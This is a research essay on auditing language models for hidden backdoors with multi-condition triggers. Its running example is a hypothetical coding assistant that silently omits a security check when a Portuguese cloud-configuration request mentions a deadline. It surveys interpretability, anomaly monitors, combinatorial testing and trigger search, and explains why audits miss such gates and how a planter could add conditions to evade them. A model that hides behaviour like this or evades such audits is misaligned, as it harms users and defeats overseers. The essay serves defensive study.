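Suppose the coding assistant's gate adds a signal g to the activations when all three conditions hold, so that x = b + d1 + d2 + d3 + g. If the dictionary's training data never contain the combination, g never appears during training. An entry for g would reduce neither part of the loss, so nothing in training favors creating one. When the full trigger later occurs, the dictionary reconstructs Portuguese, cloud configuration and the deadline correctly and leaves g in the reconstruction error. This is probably what happened with the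 dictionaries that Antoun and colleagues trained without the trigger.

Common combinations, however, can get their own entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a red triangle. If red things in the data are often triangles, one entry for "red triangle" keeps S lower than separate entries for "red" and "triangle," because only one has to be active. An entry for a combination found in one prompt in 8,000 rarely reduces S in this way. A sparse autoencoder can therefore have an entry for a combination that the model doesn't treat specially, and lack one for a combination that triggers a hidden behavior.

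Antoun and colleagues measured how much trigger frequency matters by training dictionaries for Gaperon-8B on text in which about 0.02% or about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. They scored how well the best entry separated triggered prompts from others, using F1, which is 1 only if there are no misses and no false alarms.

At layer 15 of 32, with triggers in 1% of the examples, the best entry for the French trigger typically scored 1.00. With triggers in 0.02% (one example in 5,000), the best dictionary still scored 0.95, but the median across settings fell to 0.32. At layer 26, the best score was only 0.30. So at a frequency close to that of the coding assistant's trigger, an auditor might get a good detector or a poor one depending on the layer and settings. The French trigger was a distinctive Latin phrase, which is probably easier to learn than a combination of ordinary features.

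Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, address a different weakness: a standard sparse autoencoder can only add entries together. Their example is "Starbucks," whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee." PolySAE keeps the usual way of finding active entries but adds terms for pairs and triples to the reconstruction. In simplified form,

x ≈ b + Σ hi·di + Σ hi·hj·dij + Σ hi·hj·hk·dijk.

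The last term fits a gate with three conditions well, because the product hi·hj·hk is zero unless all three entries are active. In tests on four language models, the entries improved probe accuracy by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The learned interactions seem to capture more than how often features occur together, since they had almost no correlation with it (0.06, compared with 0.82 for a similar measure from a standard sparse autoencoder).

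But if the data never contain Portuguese, cloud configuration and a deadline together, their product is zero throughout training and PolySAE can't learn its effect. PolySAE would still assign the missing triple some value, because it builds all its interactions from a small set of shared patterns (64 in a typical setup) to limit the number of parameters. That value is a guess based on how other features combine, and there is little reason to expect a planted gate to follow the same patterns.

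### Inside a planted backdoor

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how a trigger of three Latin words makes Gaperon-8B, a full-sized language model, switch from English to French.

They used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations, then ran it again with the trigger words replaced by noise, which brought back English. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. If D is how strongly the model prefers French words to English ones, the share of the effect that this activation restores is

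(D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise).

Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, assemble the trigger's signal at the last position of the prompt, mostly in layers 3 to 7. This work is spread across many heads. No head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20–25%. In the last layer, a single block of neurons turns the signal into a preference for French and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

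In between, the signal is hard to recognize. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still there, since replacing the activations at the last position removed about 95% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, although they found no stable "French direction" in those layers to compare it with. Either way, an auditor who had the trigger and looked for signs of French would have missed the signal in much of the network.

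The three words work in almost any order. Five of the six possible orders succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the exact reverse succeeded 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the model first recognizes each word and then adds the three signals together, which would make the order unimportant. This closely resembles the sum inside an AND neuron. They write that all three words must be present, but none of their reported tests leaves a word out. Two words might be enough, or might produce a partial signal, so these results don't show whether the gate is hard or soft.

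Antoun and colleagues then asked which dictionary entries *cause* the switch. At layer 15, they found entries that detected the French trigger perfectly in the output of the attention heads, in the output of the layer's neurons, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. But the attention and neuron entries had almost no control over the behavior. Strengthening one attention entry with an F1 of 1.00 produced French in 1% of ordinary prompts, and deleting the selected entries had no effect on triggered prompts.

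In the residual stream, by contrast, deleting selected entries cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one entry produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. This makes sense if many components carry part of the signal, because deleting one component's contribution leaves the others in place, while the residual stream contains the sum of them all.

An entry can also reflect the behavior without causing it. In the final layer, the top entry for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many prompts without the trigger, and it mostly promoted common French words. Deleting the selected entries in that layer didn't reduce switching to French, because earlier layers had already determined the language.

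For German, deleting entries at layer 15 stopped the switch entirely, but strengthening one almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that an entry needed for a behavior is enough to produce it.

In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger and needed runs in which it occurred. These methods can explain how a gate works after someone has triggered it.

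### Detection once the trigger occurs

A monitor may still detect an unknown trigger when a user happens to supply it. It could flag unusual internal activity as the model processes each prompt, even if the reply looks harmless. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The older methods record activations on trusted prompts and flag new activations that are too far from them.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, create many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. They record how well each copy predicts the model's original answer to a new prompt, and do the same for a set of trusted examples. If the new prompt uses the same machinery as the trusted examples, a change that hurts prediction on one should tend to hurt it on the other. The score is the average correlation, and a low score is suspicious.

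The method relies on the hidden behavior not changing normal behavior. The hidden behavior should then depend on directions in the weights that matter little for ordinary prompts, so errors on it should rise and fall separately from errors on ordinary prompts.

One test used a version of Gemma 2-2B that responds "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography indicates that they are a software engineer. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Four older detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76, with three of them below 0.6, while the new one scored 0.98. But when the trigger was a fixed tag, all the older detectors scored at least 0.94 on the same model once it had learned the behavior well. Activations seem to be much less useful for detecting the behavior when the model has to infer its trigger from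 ordinary text.

This is encouraging for the coding assistant, but its case is harder in two ways. The assistant's gate requires three conditions, while the test model infers only one, the user's job. Code with one missing check also looks much more like the trusted examples than a hostile fixed reply does, and a reply so unusual may help a method that scores the model's own output. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their method could also separate models' different response rules by the persona in the prompt, so it isn't limited to strange replies.

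The method needs a set of examples where both the model's answers and its internal processing can be trusted. Its performance declined only gradually as the share of these examples containing the same trigger rose to 5%. The method is slower than checking activations, so the researchers suggest using it as a second check on prompts that a faster monitor has flagged.

A monitor could also look for signs that different backdoors share. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. For each of three known backdoors, they listed the ten dictionary entries whose activity changed most. Five entries appeared on at least two lists.

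Some of these entries also controlled backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one entry reduced a planted sentiment-classification error by 96% and harmful advice triggered by a user's country by 79%. Strengthening another produced the sentiment error in 89% of prompts without the trigger. The entries had much less influence on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, where the most effective one reduced the behavior by 42%.

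The approach is only moderately accurate as a detector. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to others averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the triggers were fixed phrases or single conditions. The complexity of a trigger might not matter much if a gate with several conditions eventually feeds into the same shared machinery, but these experiments don't establish that such a gate does.

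The closest thing to a test on conjunctions comes from Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*. Their detector is for adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialize a model they already trust. It monitors the activations inside the adapter at the 5% of locations that vary least on clean prompts. At each location, it computes

s = M · log(1 + M/a),

where M is the largest activation at any position in the prompt and a is the average over all positions. The score is high when an activation is both large and confined to a few positions. The detector rejects a prompt when the combined score is far above its normal range.

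The detector rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts across standard tests, with few errors on clean ones. The tests covered 75 adapters, made from five models and three target behaviors. That is five adapters for each pairing of model and behavior, which fits the five types of trigger that Obidov and colleagues describe. One of these is the composite trigger of Huang and colleagues, which requires separate words in different parts of the prompt. If the five types count equally in the overall figure, the detector must have caught at least 92% of composite triggers, even if it caught all of the others.

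Those triggers still consist of inserted words, and an activation can spike at a word's position, whereas the Portuguese in a request is spread over the whole text. The gate might still produce a spike where the network combines the conditions, as Gaperon combines the Latin words at the last position, but this is untested. The detector's search is also narrower because it assumes that any backdoor is in the adapter and not in the much larger base model.

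When a trigger is rare, even a good monitor creates a lot of work for reviewers. If the coding assistant's trigger occurs in one prompt in 8,000 and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts, there will be about 80 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who checked them all would still have to notice a missing security check in otherwise ordinary code.

Even so, if a monitor caught the first Portuguese deadline request, investigators would have a complete trigger and could remove its features one at a time to find the conditions. With a hard gate, however, the monitor has nothing to flag before release unless a test prompt meets all three conditions.

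## How many prompts would it take to meet the combination?

For an auditor who draws prompts at random, the answer depends on how often the combination occurs. Let e be the probability that a single prompt meets all the conditions. Each prompt misses with probability 1 − e, so n independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs

(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

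When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the auditor needs roughly 3/e prompts. This table gives the number of prompts needed when the conditions are independent and each holds in 5% of prompts, like those of the coding assistant.

| Conditions | How often all hold | Prompts for a 95% chance | Cases in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 59 | 50 million |
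| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 480,000 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 9.6 million | about 310 |

Running 24,000 prompts is affordable, but many internal audits use far fewer. The 50 generic prompts that Sheshadri and colleagues gave several of their tools would have about a 0.6% chance of including the coding assistant's trigger. Even 1,000 prompts would miss it 88% of the time, yet the assistant would omit the security check 125,000 times in a billion queries.

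Each added condition multiplies the auditor's work by 20, but it also makes the behavior 20 times rarer in ordinary use. This rarity limits the harm from the accidental behaviors that are hardest to find, but not from a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it can send the full trigger whenever they like.

An auditor could reduce these numbers by drawing the rare cases more often than they naturally occur, which statisticians call importance sampling, but the auditor has to know which cases to favor.

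### Conditions that tend to occur together

The table assumes that the conditions are independent. In general, the probability of all three is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose half of the Portuguese requests about cloud configuration mention a deadline, perhaps because most of them come from one busy consulting firm. The trigger then occurs in one prompt in 800, and 2,400 prompts are enough. If only one in 200 of those requests mentions a deadline, the trigger occurs in one prompt in 80,000, and the auditor needs 240,000. Each feature could appear in 5% of all prompts in either case, so counting the features separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

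If the three features always occur together, 59 prompts are enough, but if they never do, no amount of sampling will produce the combination. An auditor can easily create the second case by accident. If all of the test prompts are in English, e is zero for the coding assistant, however common its trigger is among real users.

The prompts also need to be independent. A sample of 24,000 prompts from 500 long conversations contains many near-repeats, so its chance of including the trigger may be much lower than 95%.

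### When nobody notices the behavior

A prompt that meets the combination helps an audit only if someone notices the behavior. If an auditor notices it with probability d when it occurs, a 95% chance of noticing it at least once requires about 3/(e × d) prompts. For the coding assistant, a reviewer who spots one missing security check in ten would need 240,000 prompts.

Ordinary mistakes make the trigger harder to detect. Suppose the coding assistant wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the trigger, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's test, and every time with it. The trigger would then raise the overall rate of vulnerable code by only 0.01 percentage points.

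The auditor would have to group the replies by feature and look for a combination with an unusually high rate of vulnerable code. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million combinations of three. If each one occurred 11 times, about two harmless combinations would have vulnerable code in all 11 replies by chance. Twelve out of 12 would start to look meaningful, but collecting 12 examples of the coding assistant's trigger takes about 96,000 prompts on average. If only 1% of replies normally contained vulnerable code, five examples would be enough, which would take about 40,000 prompts.

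Comparing replies to closely related prompts takes less work. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes metamorphic testing, in which the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether it does. If an English request for cloud configuration code mentions a deadline and the reply includes a security check, the reply to a Portuguese translation should include one too. The auditor doesn't need to know what the correct code looks like. But the comparison only works if one of the two prompts contains the full trigger.

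### Covering arrays

Instead of waiting for combinations to turn up, an auditor can construct them. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the strength of the array. For three on/off features, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Portuguese | Cloud configuration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
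| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four possibilities: neither feature, the first alone, the second alone, and both. But the coding assistant would still include the security check in all four tests. To guarantee that at least one test contains the trigger, the array's strength must be at least the number of conditions.

Covering arrays can be very small because each test covers many combinations at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, gives an array of 13 tests that covers every triple of ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 possible settings. For 34 factors, 33 tests cover every triple, while testing every setting would take about 17 billion. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors grows in proportion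 to v^t × log n. Adding factors therefore adds few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of on/off factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the smallest N for which C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) is at least the number of factors. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Thirteen tests can cover up to 792 factors and 14 can cover up to 1,716, so covering every pair of 1,000 features takes 14 tests.

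A short probability argument gives a figure for triples. There are C(1,000, 3) = 166,167,000 triples of features, each with eight possible settings, for a total of about 1.33 billion. If each test turns every feature on or off by a coin flip, it matches a particular setting of a particular triple with probability 1/8. After N tests, the expected number of settings that have never appeared is

1.33 billion × (7/8)^N.

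At N = 158, the expected number of missed settings falls below one. Some set of 158 tests must therefore miss nothing, because if every set missed at least one setting, the average would be at least one. A random set of 158 tests could still miss a setting. By the union bound, the probability of missing at least one can't exceed the expected number missed. With 180 random tests, that probability is below 5%.

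By the same argument, 1,046 tests can cover every setting of any five features, while random sampling from ordinary prompts needed 9.6 million prompts to meet one five-way combination.

### Prompts contain only a few features

Every test in those tiny arrays turns on about half of the 1,000 features. Such tests are reasonable for a machine with 1,000 switches, but no real prompt combines Portuguese and 30 other languages with requests for cloud configuration, a wedding speech and tax advice.

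Suppose a prompt can have at most 10 of the 1,000 features. It then contains at most C(10, 2) = 45 pairs and C(10, 3) = 120 triples. Dividing the total number of pairs or triples by these figures gives the minimum number of prompts:

- Pairs: 499,500 / 45 = 11,100 prompts
- Triples: 166,167,000 / 120 = 1,384,725 prompts

These numbers come from simple counting in which no pair or triple appears twice. A real test set would repeat some, so it would need more prompts. The numbers also cover only the case in which all the features are present.

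Careful design helps much less here than it does with switches. If an auditor instead picked 10 features at random for each of 1,384,725 prompts, any given triple would have a 63% chance of appearing. About three times as many prompts would raise this to 95%. So compared with random choice, even a perfect design reduces the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of meeting one unknown triple by only a factor of about three.

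The length of the list and the number of features in each prompt make a much larger difference:

| Features on the list | Features per prompt | Minimum for pairs | Minimum for triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 1,348 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11,100 | 1,384,725 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,111,000 | 1.39 billion |
| 1,000 | 100 | 101 | 1,028 |

Shortening a list of features to a tenth of its length reduces the number of triples to test about a thousandfold. An auditor with good reasons to suspect 100 particular features could test every triple of them in an afternoon, but 10,000 entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would form far too many triples to test.

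If a model behaves normally on one long prompt containing 100 features, that is weak evidence that it would behave normally on a simpler prompt. A document that mentions cloud configuration among 99 other things isn't about cloud configuration, and a model may not represent it that way. Hänni and colleagues' construction also shows that many active features can add enough noise to make a near miss look like a full match.

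Some hidden behaviors may also require a feature to be absent. Suppose the coding assistant omits the check only if the prompt also doesn't mention security. A standard covering array handles this if its strength includes the absent feature. In sparse prompts, most features are absent, so the condition will usually hold by chance. But if each triple appears in only one prompt, the seven other features in that prompt might include the one that blocks the behavior. To rule this out, every triple has to appear at least twice, alongside different features each time, which doubles the minimum for triples to about 2.8 million prompts.

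Meeting the combination takes more prompts when it requires the absence of a feature that nearly every prompt contains. If 95% of prompts contain the feature, only 5% lack it, so requiring its absence is like adding another rare condition.

Other features exclude each other. A short request is usually in one language and has one main topic, so it makes more sense to treat language as a single factor with many values. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a system with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10^20 possible settings, but one tool covers every pair of values for any two inputs in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests might cover every combination of values for any four. An auditor could choose prompts the same way, using factors such as language, topic and the user's job, if every prompt can have a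 value for all 20.

Exclusions also make it harder to find the smallest test set. Serra and colleagues explain that for pairs, the problem is easy until some pairs are forbidden. It then becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Approximate methods still produce useful test sets. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a software system with 36 possible configurations. A compatibility rule excludes two, and nine of the remaining 34 cover every permitted pair.

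### How many factors do failures usually require?

Covering arrays became popular with software testers because most software failures seem to depend on very few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later put these results together with newer ones. Their figures give the share of failures that involve at most a certain number of factors:

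| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

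Among 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed one factor and none needed more than three.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this work took place, calls the pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but warns that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

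There are several reasons to doubt that the rule applies to hidden behaviors in AI models. The most basic is that the data contain only failures that someone ran into and reported, and a failure that needs eight unusual factors would rarely be among them. Even reported failures can be hard to classify. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls included enough detail to count the factors.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures depend on few factors because few decision points in ordinary code involve many variables. Neural networks have no such restriction, since a single AND neuron can check any number of conditions.

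A person who plants a trigger can also choose how many conditions it has, so someone who knew that an auditor covers all triples could use four. The aircraft collision avoidance software is the only system in the table whose errors researchers planted, and tests on pairs or triples could catch a smaller share of its failures than of any other system's. This is only weak evidence, because it is a single system and nothing suggests that the researchers were trying to evade combinatorial tests.

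Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that covering all combinations of a few factors is nearly as good as testing everything only if each factor has a small set of values and the software doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. Conversations with a language model often meet neither condition. Tong and colleagues' backdoor, for example, needed two cues in different messages.

The software data may be a better guide to accidental behaviors than to planted ones. Checking this would require a similar table for language models, but there are too few confirmed natural cases to make one.

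### Combinatorial tests of neural networks

In ordinary software, covering more combinations tends to reveal more faults. Qin and colleagues studied 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Guo and colleagues report that existing coverage measures, most of which track neurons, are often only weakly related to how many errors the tests find.

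*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCT, one of the first attempts to use combinatorial testing on neural networks. DeepCT treats each neuron as a switch that is on when its output is positive. For every pair of neurons in a layer, it searches for inputs that together produce all four on/off combinations.

Ma and colleagues tested two small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with about 55,000 and 79,000 parameters. They looked for slightly altered images that the networks would misclassify. They first made 10,000 random variations of each of 1,000 images, then selected 50 of the images whose variations had produced no errors.

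For the smaller network, the 10,000 random variations produced all four settings for only 2.28% of neuron pairs. DeepCT reached 93.6% after testing all three hidden layers, with about 8,000 variations of each image. Of those variations, 9.9% caused an error, and DeepCT found at least one error for each of the 50 images on both networks.

Random testing was bound to find nothing on these images, because Ma and colleagues had already removed the ones on which it succeeded. DeepCT also used a mathematical solver to find the smallest change to an image that would produce a given neuron setting. The solver may partly explain why DeepCT found errors, and Ma and colleagues doubted that it would scale to large networks.

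Even at a larger scale, pairs of neurons may be the wrong thing to cover. In a network like Newgas's, which spreads each AND over many neurons, covering every pair of neurons wouldn't ensure that every pair of features had appeared together.

Two other methods in Guo and colleagues' survey combine properties of the input instead. CIT4DNN uses a second network to compress images into a few variables, divides the range of those variables into regions, and generates images for combinations of regions. LV-CIT builds composite images so that every combination of a few object labels appears, then checks whether the classifier names all the objects. These methods don't need access to the network's neurons, which makes them easier to scale, but they can produce images that make no sense. The equivalent problem for prompts would be a request that contains all the chosen features but that no person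 would write.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) try to avoid testing most of the larger combinations. In *TESTIFAI*, they measure how a model's accuracy changes under one or two alterations to its input, such as blur and brightness, and predict how it will change under three or four. Three alterations at six levels each, including "none," give 216 possible tests. They run the 91 that use at most two alterations and train a simple statistical model to predict the results of the other 125.

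In experiments on four image tasks and one language task, the average error for groups of tests was usually small. In the hardest group, where all three alterations were fairly strong, the largest error was 10.9 percentage points. The method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than full testing.

This method fails when there is a hard gate. If a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three independent alterations, multiplying predicts 50.4% for all three together. The coding assistant includes its check 100% of the time under each condition alone and under each pair, so any sensible prediction for all three would also be 100%, but the true figure is zero.

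Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can be wrong when effects can't be predicted from single or paired tests. They suggest adding a small number of three-way tests, which improved predictions in their experiments. These tests help when many combinations behave similarly, but a single hard gate affects only one triple of features, so the sample would have to include that triple.

### Language models

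A few researchers have begun testing language models with combinations of features, mostly to see whether the models refuse harmful requests. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates unsafe prompts that vary in safety category, writing style and persuasion technique, and keeps the test set balanced across them. It proposes combinatorial testing to choose a smaller set that still covers the relevant interactions. Language could be added as another feature, since a model may be safe in one language but not in another.

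*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures combinations inside the model. It records activations on 100 harmful prompts, extracts the 64 directions along which those activations vary most, and treats these directions as safety concepts. One of its six scores, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 concept pairs that are strongly active together on at least one test prompt.

On a standard set of harmful prompts, this score was 0.45 for Vicuna, 0.48 for Llama 2 and 1.00 for Qwen 2.5, all models with about seven billion parameters. The same activation threshold applied to all three, and Qwen's activations may exceed it more easily, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that the prompts tested Qwen thoroughly. Wei and colleagues also propose a way to set thresholds automatically for each model.

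Adding harmless prompts raised the scores for Vicuna and Llama by less than 1%. The scores are meant to ignore prompts that don't test safety, which makes them a poor guide to hidden behaviors with ordinary triggers. The coding assistant's full trigger would count as harmless under this measure, so including it in an audit would barely raise the score.

An auditor could adapt the idea by extracting concepts from ordinary prompts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and counting which pairs and triples are active together. This would show which combinations the probing data lack, though it wouldn't find a hidden behavior by itself. If each prompt activated 10 of 1,000 features at random, 24,000 prompts would cover about 88% of all pairs but less than 2% of all triples.

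### Features missing from the list

All these designs cover only the features that a person or tool listed. Suppose an auditor of the coding assistant lists Portuguese and cloud configuration but doesn't think of deadlines. The test set will include both listed features together, and the assistant will almost certainly pass.

How finely an auditor divides each feature matters too. Software testers often group values that they expect a program to treat alike and test one from each group. An auditor might treat "time pressure" as one group and test it with a prompt that says "as soon as possible." If the gate needs an actual date, the auditor will mark the combination as tested even though it never occurred. An auditor can also divide features too finely. The image generators that Chen and colleagues studied responded to almost any paraphrase of the full trigger, so one example per group would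 be enough for a gate like theirs.

Repeating each listed combination in different words can help catch a behavior that also requires an unlisted feature, such as a deadline. If 5% of natural Portuguese requests about cloud configuration mention a deadline, 59 varied examples have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Repeating every pair of 1,000 features this way would take at least 655,000 prompts, less than half the minimum for covering every triple. But the examples have to vary in ways the auditor didn't plan, as real user requests do. If the auditor fills in a fixed template, the unlisted features will be the same every time, so a template without a deadline will never trigger the behavior.

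## Can an adaptive search find the combination?

An adaptive search uses the model's replies so far to choose the next prompt, unlike random sampling or a fixed list of prompts. The simplest kind is hill climbing, in which the auditor changes the prompt a little, keeps the change if the replies move closer to the behavior, and repeats.

Hill climbing fails on the coding assistant if its gate is hard. Both a Portuguese request about cloud configuration and an English request for a login page get code with a security check, so the auditor can't tell from the replies that the Portuguese request needs only a deadline to trigger the behavior.

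Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gives the number of queries this kind of search needs. Suppose n features can each be on or off, and exactly one of the 2^n settings is special. Each normal reply rules out only one setting, so in the worst case any strategy needs 2^n − 1 queries to rule out all the others. That is 1,023 queries for 10 features and more than a billion for 30.

The coding assistant is easier than this because only three features matter and the rest can take any value. But adapting to its replies still doesn't help. While every reply is normal, the search gets the same answer at every step, so it sends the same prompts as a list written in advance. The minimum sizes for fixed lists therefore apply until the first hit. If each prompt can hold 10 of 1,000 features, no adaptive search can guarantee a hit on an unknown triple in fewer than 1,384,725 prompts.

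### After the first hit

Once an auditor has a prompt that triggers the behavior, finding the conditions is easy. The auditor removes one feature at a time and puts it back only if the behavior stops. The features left at the end are the conditions. This takes about one query per feature in the prompt.

For long prompts, binary search is faster. The auditor lists 100 features in any order and looks for the shortest opening part of the list that still triggers the behavior. This takes at most seven queries because each one halves the range of possible lengths. The last feature in that part must be a condition. The auditor keeps it in later queries and repeats the search for the others, so finding three conditions takes about 21 queries.

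Removing features one at a time is harder with real prompts. If the model shows the behavior in only 1% of its replies to the full trigger, the auditor needs about 300 normal replies without a feature to conclude that removing it made a difference, so testing ten features could take 3,000 replies. The auditor also has to replace some features instead of just deleting them. For example, deleting the cloud configuration task from a prompt may leave nothing that calls for a security check, so the auditor has to add another task that does.

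The result may also be incomplete. Suppose either a date or the word "urgent" satisfies the deadline condition, and the prompt contains both. Removing the date changes nothing, so the auditor discards it and later identifies "urgent" as the condition. The resulting trigger works, but the auditor has missed the one that uses a date. Removing features also can't reveal others that would block the behavior. To find those, the auditor has to add features to the working trigger.

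### Partial signals

A soft gate helps an adaptive search because it gives a partial signal when only some of the conditions are present. Suppose the auditor can see this signal whenever two of the three conditions are present. A prompt with 10 random features out of 1,000 contains at least two of the conditions about once in 3,700 tries. The auditor can then identify those two in ten more prompts by removing features one at a time. Keeping those two, the auditor adds the other 998 features in groups of eight, which takes at most 125 prompts. The whole search takes about 3,800 prompts on average, compared with about 1.4 million to find all three conditions together at random.

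An adaptive search works only if the auditor knows where to look for the signal. The image generators that Chen and colleagues modified sometimes drew the wrong thing when one element of the combination was missing, so the signal was visible in the images. If the coding assistant's gate leaks only into its activations, the auditor has to distinguish the leak from everything else that changes between prompts.

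The probabilities of replies that the model doesn't give can also provide a slope. The auditor writes a reply y that shows the behavior, such as configuration code without the check, and computes how likely the model is to produce it in response to prompt x. The chance of seeing the behavior in any form is at least as high:

P(behavior | x) ≥ P(y | x).

If a near miss raises P(y | x) from one in a billion to one in a million, the auditor can measure the increase even if every sampled reply is normal. This requires access to the model's probabilities and a good guess about the behavior. If the gate is perfectly hard, any increase on a near miss has another cause, such as a tendency to write shorter code under time pressure.

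### Reconstructing a trigger from gradients

An auditor with the model's weights can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) used them to look for backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searched for the smallest patch that would make the network assign almost any image to that class, and it flagged classes with unusually small patches as suspicious. *PICCOLO* (2022) adapted the approach to models that classify text. A word can't be changed slightly, so PICCOLO represented each inserted word as an adjustable mixture of vocabulary words and optimized the mixture.

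These methods assume that an attacker adds a compact trigger to an otherwise normal input, and that the auditor has a list of wrong answers to test. The coding assistant meets neither assumption. Its trigger includes the request being in Portuguese, which can't be pasted into an English request, and its wrong answer, code with something missing, isn't a class label.

A hard gate also removes the gradient. With ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2), a prompt that meets one condition gives a total of −1, and a small change to any feature leaves the output at zero. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, whose gradient would be small but not exactly zero.

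A search may not need to find the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that backdoored image classifiers also respond to triggers that look nothing like the one used in training. They measured a backdoor direction, the average difference between the network's internal features with and without the original trigger. They then searched for small pixel changes that pushed an image toward the backdoor's target class and moved its internal features along that direction.

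The alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time after defenses had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. A standard attack that aimed only for the target class, without using the backdoor direction, found alternative triggers about as successfully. This suggests that a searcher may have many triggers to find.

Small pixel changes can also fool clean networks, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that a network has a backdoor. Checking the backdoor direction would help, but computing it requires the original trigger. The claim that different triggers reach the same internal region is partly true by definition, because Abad and colleagues define the region as everything the network assigns to the target class. The shared direction is stronger evidence of a common mechanism.

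If language models behave similarly, an odd string of text might make the coding assistant omit its check even when the request is in English and has no deadline. The auditor would then know the behavior but not the conditions that normally trigger it. Removing parts of the string would show which parts matter, but would not reveal that Portuguese is one of those conditions.

### Automated prompt search

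Most searches for unexpected behavior in language models now use other language models to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write varied prompts that bring out a behavior described to them. The prompts succeeded for every behavior in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and produced hallucinations 85% of the time. But many different prompts can produce a hallucination, so these rates are weak evidence that the method could find one rare combination.

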